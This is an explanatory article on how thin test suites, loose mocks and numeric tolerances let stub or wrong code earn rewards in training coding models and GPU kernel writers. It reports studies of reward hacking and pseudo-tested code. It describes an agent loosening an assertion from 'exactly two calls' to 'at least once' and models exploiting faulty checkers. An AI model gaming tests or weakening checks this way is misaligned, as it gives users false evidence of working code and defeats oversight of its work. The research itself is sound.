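Everyday use usually involves no reward, but agents often write both the code and the tests. A faulty mock can then mislead the agent into stopping work once everything passes, and the user into taking the passing tests as evidence that the code works.

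### Do agents mock too much, and how well?

Hora and Robbes analysed 1.2 million commits and found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other contributors' test commits.

Part of that gap reflects which projects use agents. Hora and Robbes compared commits within the same repository. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical figures were 36% and 28%, a small difference by their statistical measure. In those with 10 to 49, the figures were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference.

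Agents also seemed to use a narrower range of stand-ins. Among the 496 repositories where agents had added mocks, 95% had at least one agent commit that used the "mock" type, while 32% had one that used a "fake". For other contributors, the figures were 91% and 57%. But the researchers identified each type by looking for words such as "mock" and "fake" in the names in the code, which is a rough guide because programmers use these terms loosely. Other contributors had also made many more test commits in some of these repositories, so they had more chances to use each type at least once.

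None of this shows that agents mocked the component under test or meant to deceive anyone. A mocked payment service and a mocked `checkout` count equally in these figures. Hora and Robbes leave the quality of the mocks to future work.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, covering 114,134 sets of accepted changes in 391 Java repositories. It detected no difference in most structural features between tests added with agents' help and tests added without it. The agent-supported tests were more likely to contain an oracle, but even the faulty `test_checkout` has one.

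Ning and colleagues measured the quality of mocks more directly. They took 165 test suites from real Java and Python projects, removed the mocks and the checks on how the code used them, and asked six language models and three coding agents to write the missing code. All three agents used DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models. On the Java tasks, 44% of DeepSeek's tests passed when it worked alone, and 71% to 89% passed when it worked as an agent that could run the tests and make repairs.

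The repairs did not make the tests better at detecting faults. The researchers introduced deliberate faults into how the code used its dependencies, such as repeating or dropping a call, and kept those that the original mock checks caught. They then counted how many of these faults the new tests caught, among the suites that passed on the correct code:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 69% | 98% |
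| DeepSeek in three coding agents | 60–71% | 70–90% |

The agents worked under a time limit and without the source code of the dependencies, so they might do better in an ordinary project. The tests always ran the real component, so the results are evidence about loose checks, not about mocking the wrong thing.

In a task from the software project Zipkin, Claude Code, running on DeepSeek, repaired a test by making a check too loose. The original test required exactly two calls to a method that looks up a database version. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, which failed. It then changed the check to "at least once", and the test passed. The new check would also accept three or more calls.

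## Why does a thin test suite reward code that does no work?

All the possible programs that would pass a task's test suite form the suite's accepted set. If the tests are fair, this set contains every correct program, along with any wrong programs that the tests fail to reject. A binary reward is 1 for every program in the set.

Adding a test can only shrink the set of programs a suite accepts, and it removes a particular stub only if the stub fails it. The stub `return xs` would still pass a hundred more tests of `dedupe` on lists without repeats. For training purposes, a suite is thin if it accepts many wrong programs, however many tests it has.

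### What gets into the accepted set

The usual check on a training task runs its tests on only two programs, the original code and the reference solution, so it doesn't show whether the tests give the right result for any other program. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that the tests for repository tasks usually come from a developer who already had the fix. That developer wanted to notice if the fix later broke, and had little reason to think about other people's wrong solutions.

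Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches (sets of code changes) for 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check. On 5,351 of these tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

The share of tasks found to have weak tests depends on which model attacks them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the reference patch on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 58% with the same tests. Some of these patches may be acceptable alternatives. The figures drop to 8% and 22% if we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

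One of the patches was supposed to make the web framework Django convert any `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to raw data, into bytes. It instead returned `b'memoryview'` every time, and it passed.

Wrong programs also earn rewards when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined 384 rewarded attempts in Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set from Nvidia, and model reviewers judged nine of them (2.3%) to be wrong fixes. In two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes that the original developer had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the bug report could earn the full reward.

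The share of rewarded programs that are wrong also depends on the policy. Suppose it writes a correct program with probability c and a wrong one that passes with probability w. The wrong share of what it gets rewarded for is then

w / (c + w).

On an easy task, many attempts are correct, so wrong programs earn a small share of the rewards. On a hard task, almost no attempts may be correct, while `return True` is no harder to write than before. If 1% of attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass the tests, two thirds of the rewards go to wrong programs.

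*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran programs by several models against the tests in TACO, an existing collection of programming-contest problems, and checked which of the passing programs were correct. On the easiest problems, 96% of the passing programs by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model were correct, as were nearly all of GPT-4o's. On the hardest, 18% of the Qwen model's passing programs were correct, compared with 63% of GPT-4o's. Both models faced the same problems and tests, so rewards based on those tests would have been much less reliable there for the weaker model.

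### Four conditions for catching a fault

A stub stays in the accepted set because no test catches it. For a test to catch a fault, four things have to happen:

1. The faulty code runs.
2. The program's state goes wrong, for instance because a variable has the wrong value.
3. The error reaches an output.
4. An assertion checks that output and rejects it.

Software testing researchers call these conditions reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. The tests for `dedupe` can fail at the second or the fourth. To see a failure at the third, suppose that another function uses `dedupe`:

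```python
def has_duplicates(xs):
    return len(dedupe(xs)) < len(xs)

assert has_duplicates([4, 4, 5])
```

If `dedupe` is the stub `return []`, it returns an empty list instead of `[4, 5]`. `has_duplicates` still returns `True` because both lists have fewer than three items, so its result doesn't reveal the error.

| Stub | Test | Faulty code runs | State goes wrong | Error reaches output | Assertion rejects it |
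|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return xs` | `dedupe([]) == []` | yes | no | no | no |
| `return xs` | `dedupe([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]` | yes | no | no | no |
| `return xs` | `set(dedupe([4, 4, 5])) == {4, 5}` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `return []` | `has_duplicates([4, 4, 5])` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `return xs` | `dedupe([4, 4, 5]) == [4, 5]` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Coverage measures only whether the code runs, and it runs in every row. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *SWE-ABS* for not relying on coverage when they strengthen benchmark tests.

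Coverage is more useful against partial implementations, provided it is measured on the reference implementation. A correct `days_in_month` has a branch for leap years, and tests that use only 2023 would leave that branch uncovered. Coverage measured on the partial version doesn't reveal this gap, because the missing branch has no lines to count.

*Ockhamareto* (2026) describes training a model to write test suites, using a reward that gives coverage no weight. If coverage were rewarded directly, a model could earn the reward with assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code but accept almost any result.

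### What training does with a passing stub

Being in the accepted set has no effect on training until the policy writes the stub. What happens then depends on the other attempts at the same task. Group-relative training, which Li and colleagues used in their comparison of rewards, gives each attempt an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s.

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and population standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

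Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are real attempts that fail, and one is a stub that passes. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The stub's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each real attempt gets about −0.38, even if it was one line away from being correct.

| Passing attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
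|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the group teaches the policy nothing.

So a lone success gets more than two and a half times the push of a success in a group where half the attempts pass. This makes sense if the success is real, because a rare solution to a hard task is worth learning from. But the formula contains only rewards, so a rare stub gets the same push. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) give this in *Kevin* as the likely reason a small model they trained to write GPU code kept cheating.

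If one of the eight attempts is a stub and another is a real solution, each gets an advantage of 1.73. Training then makes both more likely, without favouring the real one.

Some training recipes leave out the division by s. Liu and colleagues, for example, did not normalise advantages in their first full training run. Without the division, a lone stub would get an advantage of 0.875, against 0.5 for each success when half the attempts pass. The rare success still gets the larger advantage, but the difference is smaller than with the division.

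The policy also has to write the stub before training can reward it. If it does so in 1% of attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one stub. If it does so in one attempt in 100,000, the stub may never appear during training.

### Why a stub differs from random noise

One might expect occasional mistakes in the reward to average out. For random mistakes this is largely true. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty rewards, uses ρ⁺ for the probability of rewarding a wrong answer and ρ⁻ for the probability of rejecting a correct one. Random errors multiply the learning signal by

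J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker rewards 30% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a correct one, J is 0.7. Correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, and the policy can't predict which wrong answers the checker will reward.

A stub that passes a fixed test suite once will normally pass it every time. The survey calls this kind of error systematic because it depends on a property of the answer. The policy can exploit the error if it produces answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce them.

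In the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the effect of a reward error depended heavily on how consistently it occurred. In one experiment, the reward wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". Training collapsed when the reward did this every time. At 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. An ordinary test suite is like the 100% case because it accepts the same wrong code every time.

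### Partial credit for a constant answer

A pass-rate reward can give a stub partial credit even when it fails some of the tests. For example, suppose a function must check whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is "no" in eight of its ten tests. A program that always answers "no" would get a reward of 0.8, but it would get 0 under a binary reward that requires passing every test.

Suppose seven honest but faulty attempts each pass six tests and earn 0.6. The group's mean is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.066, so the constant answer has an advantage of 0.175 / 0.066, or about 2.65, the same as the lone stub that passed everything. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.2 gives the same advantage as a lead of 1.

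An attempt that passed nine tests would earn more reward than always returning "no", and training would then favour real logic. But a policy whose attempts at real logic are right only 60% or 70% of the time loses reward by making them, and it may converge on "no" before those attempts improve enough.

If every test expects the same answer, a program that always returns that answer earns full reward, even when the reward is binary. He et al. warn that randomly generated inputs can produce such a suite for yes/no problems. They have a language model list the possible kinds of answer and write a separate input generator for each, so that the suite includes both yes and no cases.

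### Are trivial programs easy to find?

A model is probably more likely to write a particular short stub than a particular full implementation, because the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every token had a probability of 99%, a particular five-token body would come out 95% of the time and a particular 300-token body only 5% of the time. A stub also requires no understanding of the task, and the same `return True` can fit thousands of different tasks.

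But the calculation ignores the many ways to write a correct function, whose probabilities add up. A model that has learned from human code also rarely starts a requested function with `return True`, so the first token of a stub may be very improbable.

For small tasks, the shortest passing program may be the right one. In Rajan's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write wrong patches without seeing the reference, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix. Some of these may have come from memory, since the benchmark is public.

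Wrong programs that earn rewards in training aren't necessarily short. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared rewarded programs from two small models. Those that failed a stronger set of tests were 24 to 29 tokens longer than those that passed it. These results don't support a general rule that training finds the shortest wrong program first, though ease of discovery is still a plausible reason to worry about stubs.

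### What happens in actual training runs

A large advantage does not guarantee that a policy trained on exploitable tests will soon learn to exploit them. EleutherAI set out to study this kind of exploitation and had trouble getting policies to learn it. Its project, djinn, has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty checker, which determines the reward, and a secure checker shows whether the program works. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaw.

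The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried single and repeated attempts, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. Unless explicitly prompted to hack, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest but buggy attempts that passed because the tests were too weak.

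Both findings make sense in terms of the accepted set. A struggling policy writes buggy attempts anyway, so it collects rewards for them from the start. Most of djinn's intended exploits are ones a policy would hardly ever write by chance, such as a magic phrase in a comment or code that reads the expected answer from the checker's memory. Stubs are much simpler than these exploits, so the slow learning is only weak evidence about stubs.

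The choice of model also mattered. EleutherAI next fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, and Qwen less than 5%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, reliably learned to hack through reinforcement learning on a large set of exploitable coding tasks.

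In a follow-up by EleutherAI, which again used fine-tuning, the earliest exploits looked accidental. At one early point, the model's reasoning didn't mention cheating for 35 of 56 exploits. Later, when exploits were common, this was true of only 32 of 192.

Zhang tested thin suites more directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python exercises, once with the original tests, about three per exercise, and once with about a hundred other tests per exercise. The model's attempts came in groups of eight, as in the calculation above. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, none of the programs that passed them also passed the stronger tests. In those groups, all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the stronger tests.

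Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and found that just under half were really wrong. Most of the others had failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests. The untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests kept rewarding errors the model made before training, and that training didn't teach it to exploit those tests.

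The variety of the wrong programs may help explain this. For the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Reinforcing one of them does little to make the others more likely, whereas reinforcing `return True` on one task could make it more likely on many others.

Three studies compared weak and strong tests on the same tasks and measured how well the trained models solved new problems:

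| Study | Model | Training tasks | New problems solved after training on weak tests | After training on strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 250 short exercises | 0.2 points lower than with strong tests | – |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | about 5,000 contest problems | 37.0% (38.5% before training) | 39.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | 4,889 repository tasks | at most 55.5% in the first 350 steps | 59.1% at step 200 |

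Zhang and colleagues tested on only 105 problems, so their difference of 2.5 points could easily be chance, though the design rules out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. With ten attempts per problem, the gap was wider, at 57% against 65%.

Liu and colleagues have the clearest result, though most of their comparisons rest on a single run. After 250 steps, the model trained on weak tests had apparently mastered 41% of its tasks, compared with 29% for the model trained on strengthened tests, but the weak-test model did worse on new problems. Wrong patches that passed the tests must account for some of its apparent mastery. The results may differ from Zhang's because of the choice of tasks. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose original tests were known to accept a wrong patch, while Zhang's audit found such errors in 77 of 250 exercises.

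A stub can earn the full reward when the test suite is weak. Stubs become a habit only if the policy writes them often enough for training to reinforce them, earns more reward from them than from honest attempts, and applies what it learns on one task to others. Constant returns seem well suited to this because they are short and fit many tasks, but none of these training studies counted them separately from other wrong programs.

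## How much working code could be deleted without failing a test?

Before language models wrote much code, researchers had measured how often tests run code without properly checking it. Some studied automatic repair tools that had found such gaps by accident, and others looked for the gaps by deleting code and rerunning the tests.

### Repair tools that deleted features

An automatic repair tool tries to fix a bug without a programmer's help. A prominent design, generate-and-validate, needs only the program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. The tool makes many small changes to the program, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the code. It runs the tests on each changed version and accepts one that passes them all. Like a policy in training, the tool succeeds if the tests pass, even if the program doesn't do what it is meant to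 do.

Three such tools seemed to work well. By their developers' counts, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, AE fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair fixed 24 of 24.

Qi and colleagues examined the patches behind these claims and found that most gave a wrong output for at least one input in the test suite, including 304 of GenProg's 414 patches. The patches still passed because many tests checked only a weak proxy for correct output. For libtiff, an image file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero. Of the 155 patches GenProg produced for libtiff, 137 gave a wrong output for at least one of the suite's inputs.

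The script that ran the tests for the PHP programming language was itself written in PHP, and the repair tool ran that script on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore break the script meant to check it. If the script crashed in a certain way, the tool counted the crash as a pass.

About 90% of the remaining, plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion, either removing one statement or block or inserting one `return` or `exit` that skips the code after it.

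| Tool | Plausible patches examined | Equivalent to a single deletion | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Deleting code made the tests pass so often because the failing test was commonly the only test of the feature that contained the bug. One libtiff bug, for example, was in a check meant to stop numbers from growing too large to store. One test showed that the check sometimes rejected valid input, but no test contained input that it should reject, so removing the check made every test pass. Removing it also reopened an old security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. Other patches stopped programs from doing ordinary things, such as setting array elements to whole numbers.

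To find out how much the tools' more elaborate searches contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It has three moves:

- It forces a condition to be always true or always false.
- It inserts an early `return`, with a value such as 0, -1 or a null pointer where the function needs one.
- It deletes a statement, along with anything nested inside it.

Kali tries these moves on the 500 statements most likely to be related to the bug. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, as many as AE and more than GenProg's 18. Three were correct, as many as the best of the other tools produced. For two of those three, the developers' own fix also only deleted an `if` statement, so deletion is occasionally the right fix. Even the wrong patches often pointed to the code that needed to change.

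These bugs came from a collection that GenProg's developers had assembled, and 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to what the program did. The problem also extended beyond C programs. Qi and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 42 plausible patches that GenProg, Kali and a third tool generated for Java bugs, of which only eight were clearly correct.

Better tests eliminated the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two of the bugs. After the researchers added a test for each of those two bugs, GenProg produced no patches.

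They offer two possible explanations. One is that GenProg could not generate the correct patches. A later repair tool could in principle write correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. The other is that GenProg's search had too little guidance. It favours candidates that pass more tests, but most of these programs initially failed only one test. A candidate could therefore either pass every test or show no progress, which made the search close to random.

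The first explanation applies much less to a language model, which can write any program and may have seen many similar ones. The second explanation has a close parallel in training, since a binary reward gives a policy no guidance when all its attempts fail. Stronger tests can remove the reward for a stub, but the policy still has to find a real solution some of the time to learn from.

### Methods that tests run but don't check

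GenProg and Kali found removable code only near known bugs. A more systematic approach is to go through a whole project and empty one method (a function that belongs to a class) at a time. A method is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but still pass when its whole body is removed.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues, who found the mocked network socket in Amazon's toolkit this way, define pseudo-tested methods by their effects. A method can change its own object, change other objects or return a value. It is *pseudo-tested* if no test detects any of these effects, and *required* if a test detects at least one. In one of their examples, a list counts how often it has changed. A test that adds an item and then checks the list's length runs the counting method, but would pass without it.

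Their procedure for finding such methods has four steps:

1. List the methods that the tests run, leaving out trivial ones such as those that only read or set a stored value.
2. Replace the body of one method with nothing or, if the method must return something, with a fixed value.
3. Run the tests, then repeat with any other fixed value for that type.
4. Report the method as pseudo-tested if the tests passed every time.

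The fixed values depend on what the method returns:

| Method returns | Replacement bodies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | empty body |
| True or false | return `true`; return `false` |
| Whole number | return 0; return 1 |
| Decimal number | return 0.0; return 0.1 |
| Single character | return a space; return `'A'` |
| Text | return an empty string; return `"A"` |
| Array | return an empty array |
| Any other object | return `null` |

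These replacements are the constant returns and empty bodies that a policy might submit. Trying two values makes it less likely that a replacement passes only because it happens to be the answer the tests expect, but it also excludes methods for which only one of the values passes. For example, the only test for `is_valid_card` used a valid number, so `return True` passes and `return False` fails, and the function is not pseudo-tested. A policy needs only one constant that passes, so the number of pseudo-tested methods understates how many methods a constant could replace.

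In 21 open-source Java projects, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that 2,540 of 28,808 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested. Every project had some, with rates from 1% to 46%. The highest rate was in SCIFIO, which reads and writes scientific images. Most of its pseudo-tested methods were in one class that adds descriptive data to medical images, and the tests never checked that data. PDFBox, a library for PDF files, had a rate of 21%, partly because some of its output is hard to check without looking at the page.

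Projects whose tests ran a larger share of their methods tended to have fewer pseudo-tested ones (correlation -0.67), but coverage predicted this only roughly. The tests of AuthZForce and XWiki Rendering ran 47% and 45% of their methods, yet 4% of the methods examined were pseudo-tested in AuthZForce and 12% in XWiki Rendering.

### Two empty streams are equal

One of the pseudo-tested methods was in Commons IO, a widely used Java library for reading and writing data. Its class `TeeOutputStream` copies whatever a program writes to it into two other streams. In Python, the test would look roughly like this:

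```python
def test_tee():
    first, second = BytesIO(), BytesIO()
    tee = TeeOutputStream(first, second)

    tee.write(b"hello")

    assert first.getvalue() == second.getvalue()
```

The assertion checks that both streams received the same data. If `write` has an empty body, both streams stay empty, so they are equal and the test passes. It would pass for any other input too, as would the test of the do-nothing `compress` and `decompress` pair.

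The researchers fixed the test by writing the same data to a third, ordinary stream and comparing both copies with it. In the Python version, it is enough to compare them with the original data:

```python
    assert first.getvalue() == b"hello"
    assert second.getvalue() == b"hello"
```

The library's developers accepted the fix. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reported eight such problems to seven projects. Seven of the problems were faults in the oracle, the part of a test that checks the result, and one was a missing input.

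In Commons Codec, a test called a method that compares how names sound but contained no assertion. When the researchers added one, they found that one of the test's examples was wrong. In Commons Collections, a test was meant to confirm that an unsupported operation raises an error. It caught the error but did not fail if none was raised.

SAT4J, a solver for logic problems, has a method that makes it faster. All 68 tests that ran this method passed without it, because the solver still reached the right answers and the tests didn't check its speed. The lead developer considered this a serious gap and wrote a test that depended on the optimisation.

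### Why developers leave these gaps

Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more tests. The developers were content to leave gaps in the tests for debugging messages, automatically generated code, rarely used features and short methods that just call another method. They wanted better tests for core features and for methods that check whether an operation is safe to perform.

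That is a reasonable use of a human team's time. Developers generally know what a method is for and want it to work, so they need tests mainly to catch mistakes, and they are unlikely to empty a method by mistake. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that a test suite with limited coverage may be good enough for people who understand the program and want a correct patch, but not for a repair tool that accepts any patch that passes.

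A policy in training is closer to the repair tool. It may understand the program far better than GenProg did, but it gets no more reward for a real solution than for a stub that also passes.

The developers' answers suggest that many of these gaps, such as untested debugging methods, are harmless in finished software. In training, though, a policy rewarded for leaving out unimportant code might also leave out code that matters. A gap affects the reward only if a task asks for the untested code, so we can't use an average over all the methods in a project to work out how many training tasks a stub would pass.

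### Newer measurements

Later studies have repeated the experiment on other projects and on smaller pieces of code. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) examined a commercial Java project from the semiconductor industry, which had more than 11,000 tests. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (2024), Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn deleted single statements as well as whole method bodies from 27 open-source Java projects. *Where Tests Fall Short* (2026), by the same three researchers, studied 30 Java classes and also deleted many lines at once.

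| Study | What the researchers deleted | Deletions that no test detected, as a share of code the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | method bodies, one at a time | 2,540 of 28,808 (9%) |
| Betka and Wagner | method bodies, one at a time | 291 of 2,041 (14%) |
| *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* | method bodies, one at a time | 578 of 7,163 (8%) |
| *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* | statements, one at a time | 722 of 50,178 (1.4%) |
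| *Where Tests Fall Short* | statements, one at a time | 67 of 1,480 (5%) |
| *Where Tests Fall Short* | lines, many together | 583 of 1,480 statements (39%) |

The rates for whole methods are fairly similar, although the definitions differ. The 8% includes methods for which only one of two constants passed the tests. Seven of the 27 projects in that study had no pseudo-tested methods.

A closer look at 25 methods helps explain the 14% in the commercial project. Fourteen of them handled secondary tasks such as logging, which the tests ran but were not meant to check. Eight had tests with no assertions, and the other three had good tests that missed something. Betka and Wagner calculate that counting pseudo-tested code as uncovered would lower the project's line coverage from 89% to 82%.

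One class accounts for much of the 39%. It fills long lookup tables, most of which its tests never use. Without that class, the figure is 238 of 1,004, or 24%. The researchers ran only the tests written for each class, and the project's other tests might have caught some of the deletions.

Tests that catch each deletion on its own can still miss several made together. In `NGram`, a class that measures how similar two pieces of text are, the researchers found no single statement that they could delete unnoticed, yet they could delete 34 of the 43 statements that the tests ran all at once. Different tools made the two measurements, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the `compress` and `decompress` pair shows how this can happen. Replacing only one of the two real functions with `return data` breaks the round trip, but replacing both restores it, and the test passes. A policy that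 writes a whole feature can leave out several parts at once, so deleting one part at a time can miss stubs that it might submit.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest figures for code used to train agents. The researchers created training tasks by damaging working code in 128 Python repositories. Removing an assignment broke at least one test in 2,661 of 5,470 attempts, removing a conditional in 2,311 of 5,288, and removing a loop in 860 of 1,945. More than half of the removals therefore caused no recorded test failure. This is much higher than the rates for single statements in the table, but it includes code that no test runs. Some removals may also not have changed what the program does, and the researchers discarded any that made the tests run for more than two minutes.

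Yang and colleagues kept only the changes that broke a test, so the undetected removals did not become tasks. Other builders of agent tasks filter them by removing function bodies. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Nexus*, record which functions a test file runs and replace the bodies of those functions with stubs. They keep the task only if at least one check then fails. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for training tasks in which an agent must rebuild a deleted feature.

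Like the usual checks on training tasks, these filters rule out only tasks that an agent could pass by submitting nothing. The median SWE-Nexus task has 35 missing function bodies but needs only one failure in each test file to be kept, so the tests may not check all 35.

In one of the smallest tasks, from the Java project Eclipse Hono, the only check is that the code returns a non-null absolute address when given an invalid web address. Judging by that description, a function that always returned the same absolute address would pass.

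*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) altered the reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, with changes such as skipping a loop or forcing a condition to be false. For 77% of the tasks, at least one altered patch passed all the original tests.

### A required function with a passing stub

Body removal is attractive because it is quick. Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018) report in *Descartes* that it took less than two and a half hours on one project, compared with nearly 57 hours for ordinary mutation testing, which makes many smaller changes. They also warn that a method can pass the body-removal check and still be poorly tested.

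The function `dedupe` is an example. It returns a list, so the natural replacements in Python are an empty list and `None`:

| Test | `return []` | `return None` | `return xs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dedupe([]) == []` | passes | fails | passes |
| `dedupe([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]` | fails | fails | passes |
| `set(dedupe([4, 4, 5])) == {4, 5}` | fails | fails | passes |

The suite catches both replacements, so `dedupe` is required, not pseudo-tested. But the identity stub, which returns its input unchanged, passes every test. Body removal doesn't include this stub because it only substitutes constant return values.

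Deleting single statements can reveal such gaps. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, 350 of the 722 statements that the researchers could delete unnoticed were inside methods that had passed the body-removal check. The reference version of `dedupe` has a statement of this kind too:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            out.append(x)    # seen.add(x) is gone
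    return out
```

Without `seen.add(x)`, the set `seen` stays empty, so every item counts as new. The function returns a copy of its input, including repeats, and all three tests still pass.

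## Why do GPU programs that compute nothing pass their checks?

Tests of ordinary software mostly check whether it works. Developers of programs for graphics processors (GPUs) also care about speed, and a program that does nothing runs very fast.

A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. AI models depend on fast kernels, but few people can write them, so researchers now train language models to do it. Many use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford University. Each task includes a reference program in PyTorch, a standard Python library for machine learning, and the model must write a faster replacement.

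*KernelBench*, the Scaling Intelligence Lab's introduction to its benchmark, describes a check that runs the reference program and its replacement on random inputs and compares their outputs. The check also calculates the speedup by dividing the reference's running time by the replacement's.

The outputs don't have to match exactly, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. For a correct value y, KernelBench accepts any value y′ for which

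|y′ − y| ≤ t + t·|y|.

The tolerance t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit formats.

### What a speed reward pays for doing nothing

To train their kernel-writing model, Kevin, Baronio and colleagues gave incorrect kernels a score of 0 and correct ones a score of

S = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time).

A correct kernel that is 10% faster than the reference earns 1.4. A kernel that passes without doing the work could be hundreds of times faster. One such kernel achieved a 374-fold speedup on KernelBench, which would earn 374.3.

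A speed reward therefore gives such a stub a far higher score than real solutions. If a group contains this stub and 15 working kernels that each score 1.4, the group's mean is 24.7, so group-relative training would make all 15 working kernels less probable.

A cap on the reward limits the stub's lead. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe training OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reward for correct kernels of

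R = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = speedup − 0.8.

A correct kernel that matches the baseline's speed earns 0.55, one three times as fast earns 0.90, and no kernel can earn more than 1. Even with this cap, a stub that passes would earn more than any slower kernel that does the computation.

### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that the largest correct value is about 0.000004. If a kernel returns only zeros, its largest error is also about 0.000004, which is 2,500 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance of 0.01.

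Two kernels in their experiments passed because of this. One wrote only 0.3% of its output, and the benchmark recorded it as 283 times faster than the reference. The researchers investigated because that speedup is physically impossible for an operation that has to move so much data.

The other kernel applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each block added up to 1, so each row of 384 blocks added up to 384 instead of 1. The recorded speedup was a believable 1.741, and for two days the researchers took it for their best result. The kernel looks like an honest mistake, since programmers often split a row into blocks, and this one only left out the necessary step of combining the results.

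| Output | Typical value | Sum of each row | Passes at 0.01? | Passes at 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct softmax | 0.0000025 | 1 | yes | yes |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Softmax on blocks of 1,024 | 0.001 | 384 | yes | no |

All zeros would pass four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues examined at the looser tolerance, and two at the tighter one.

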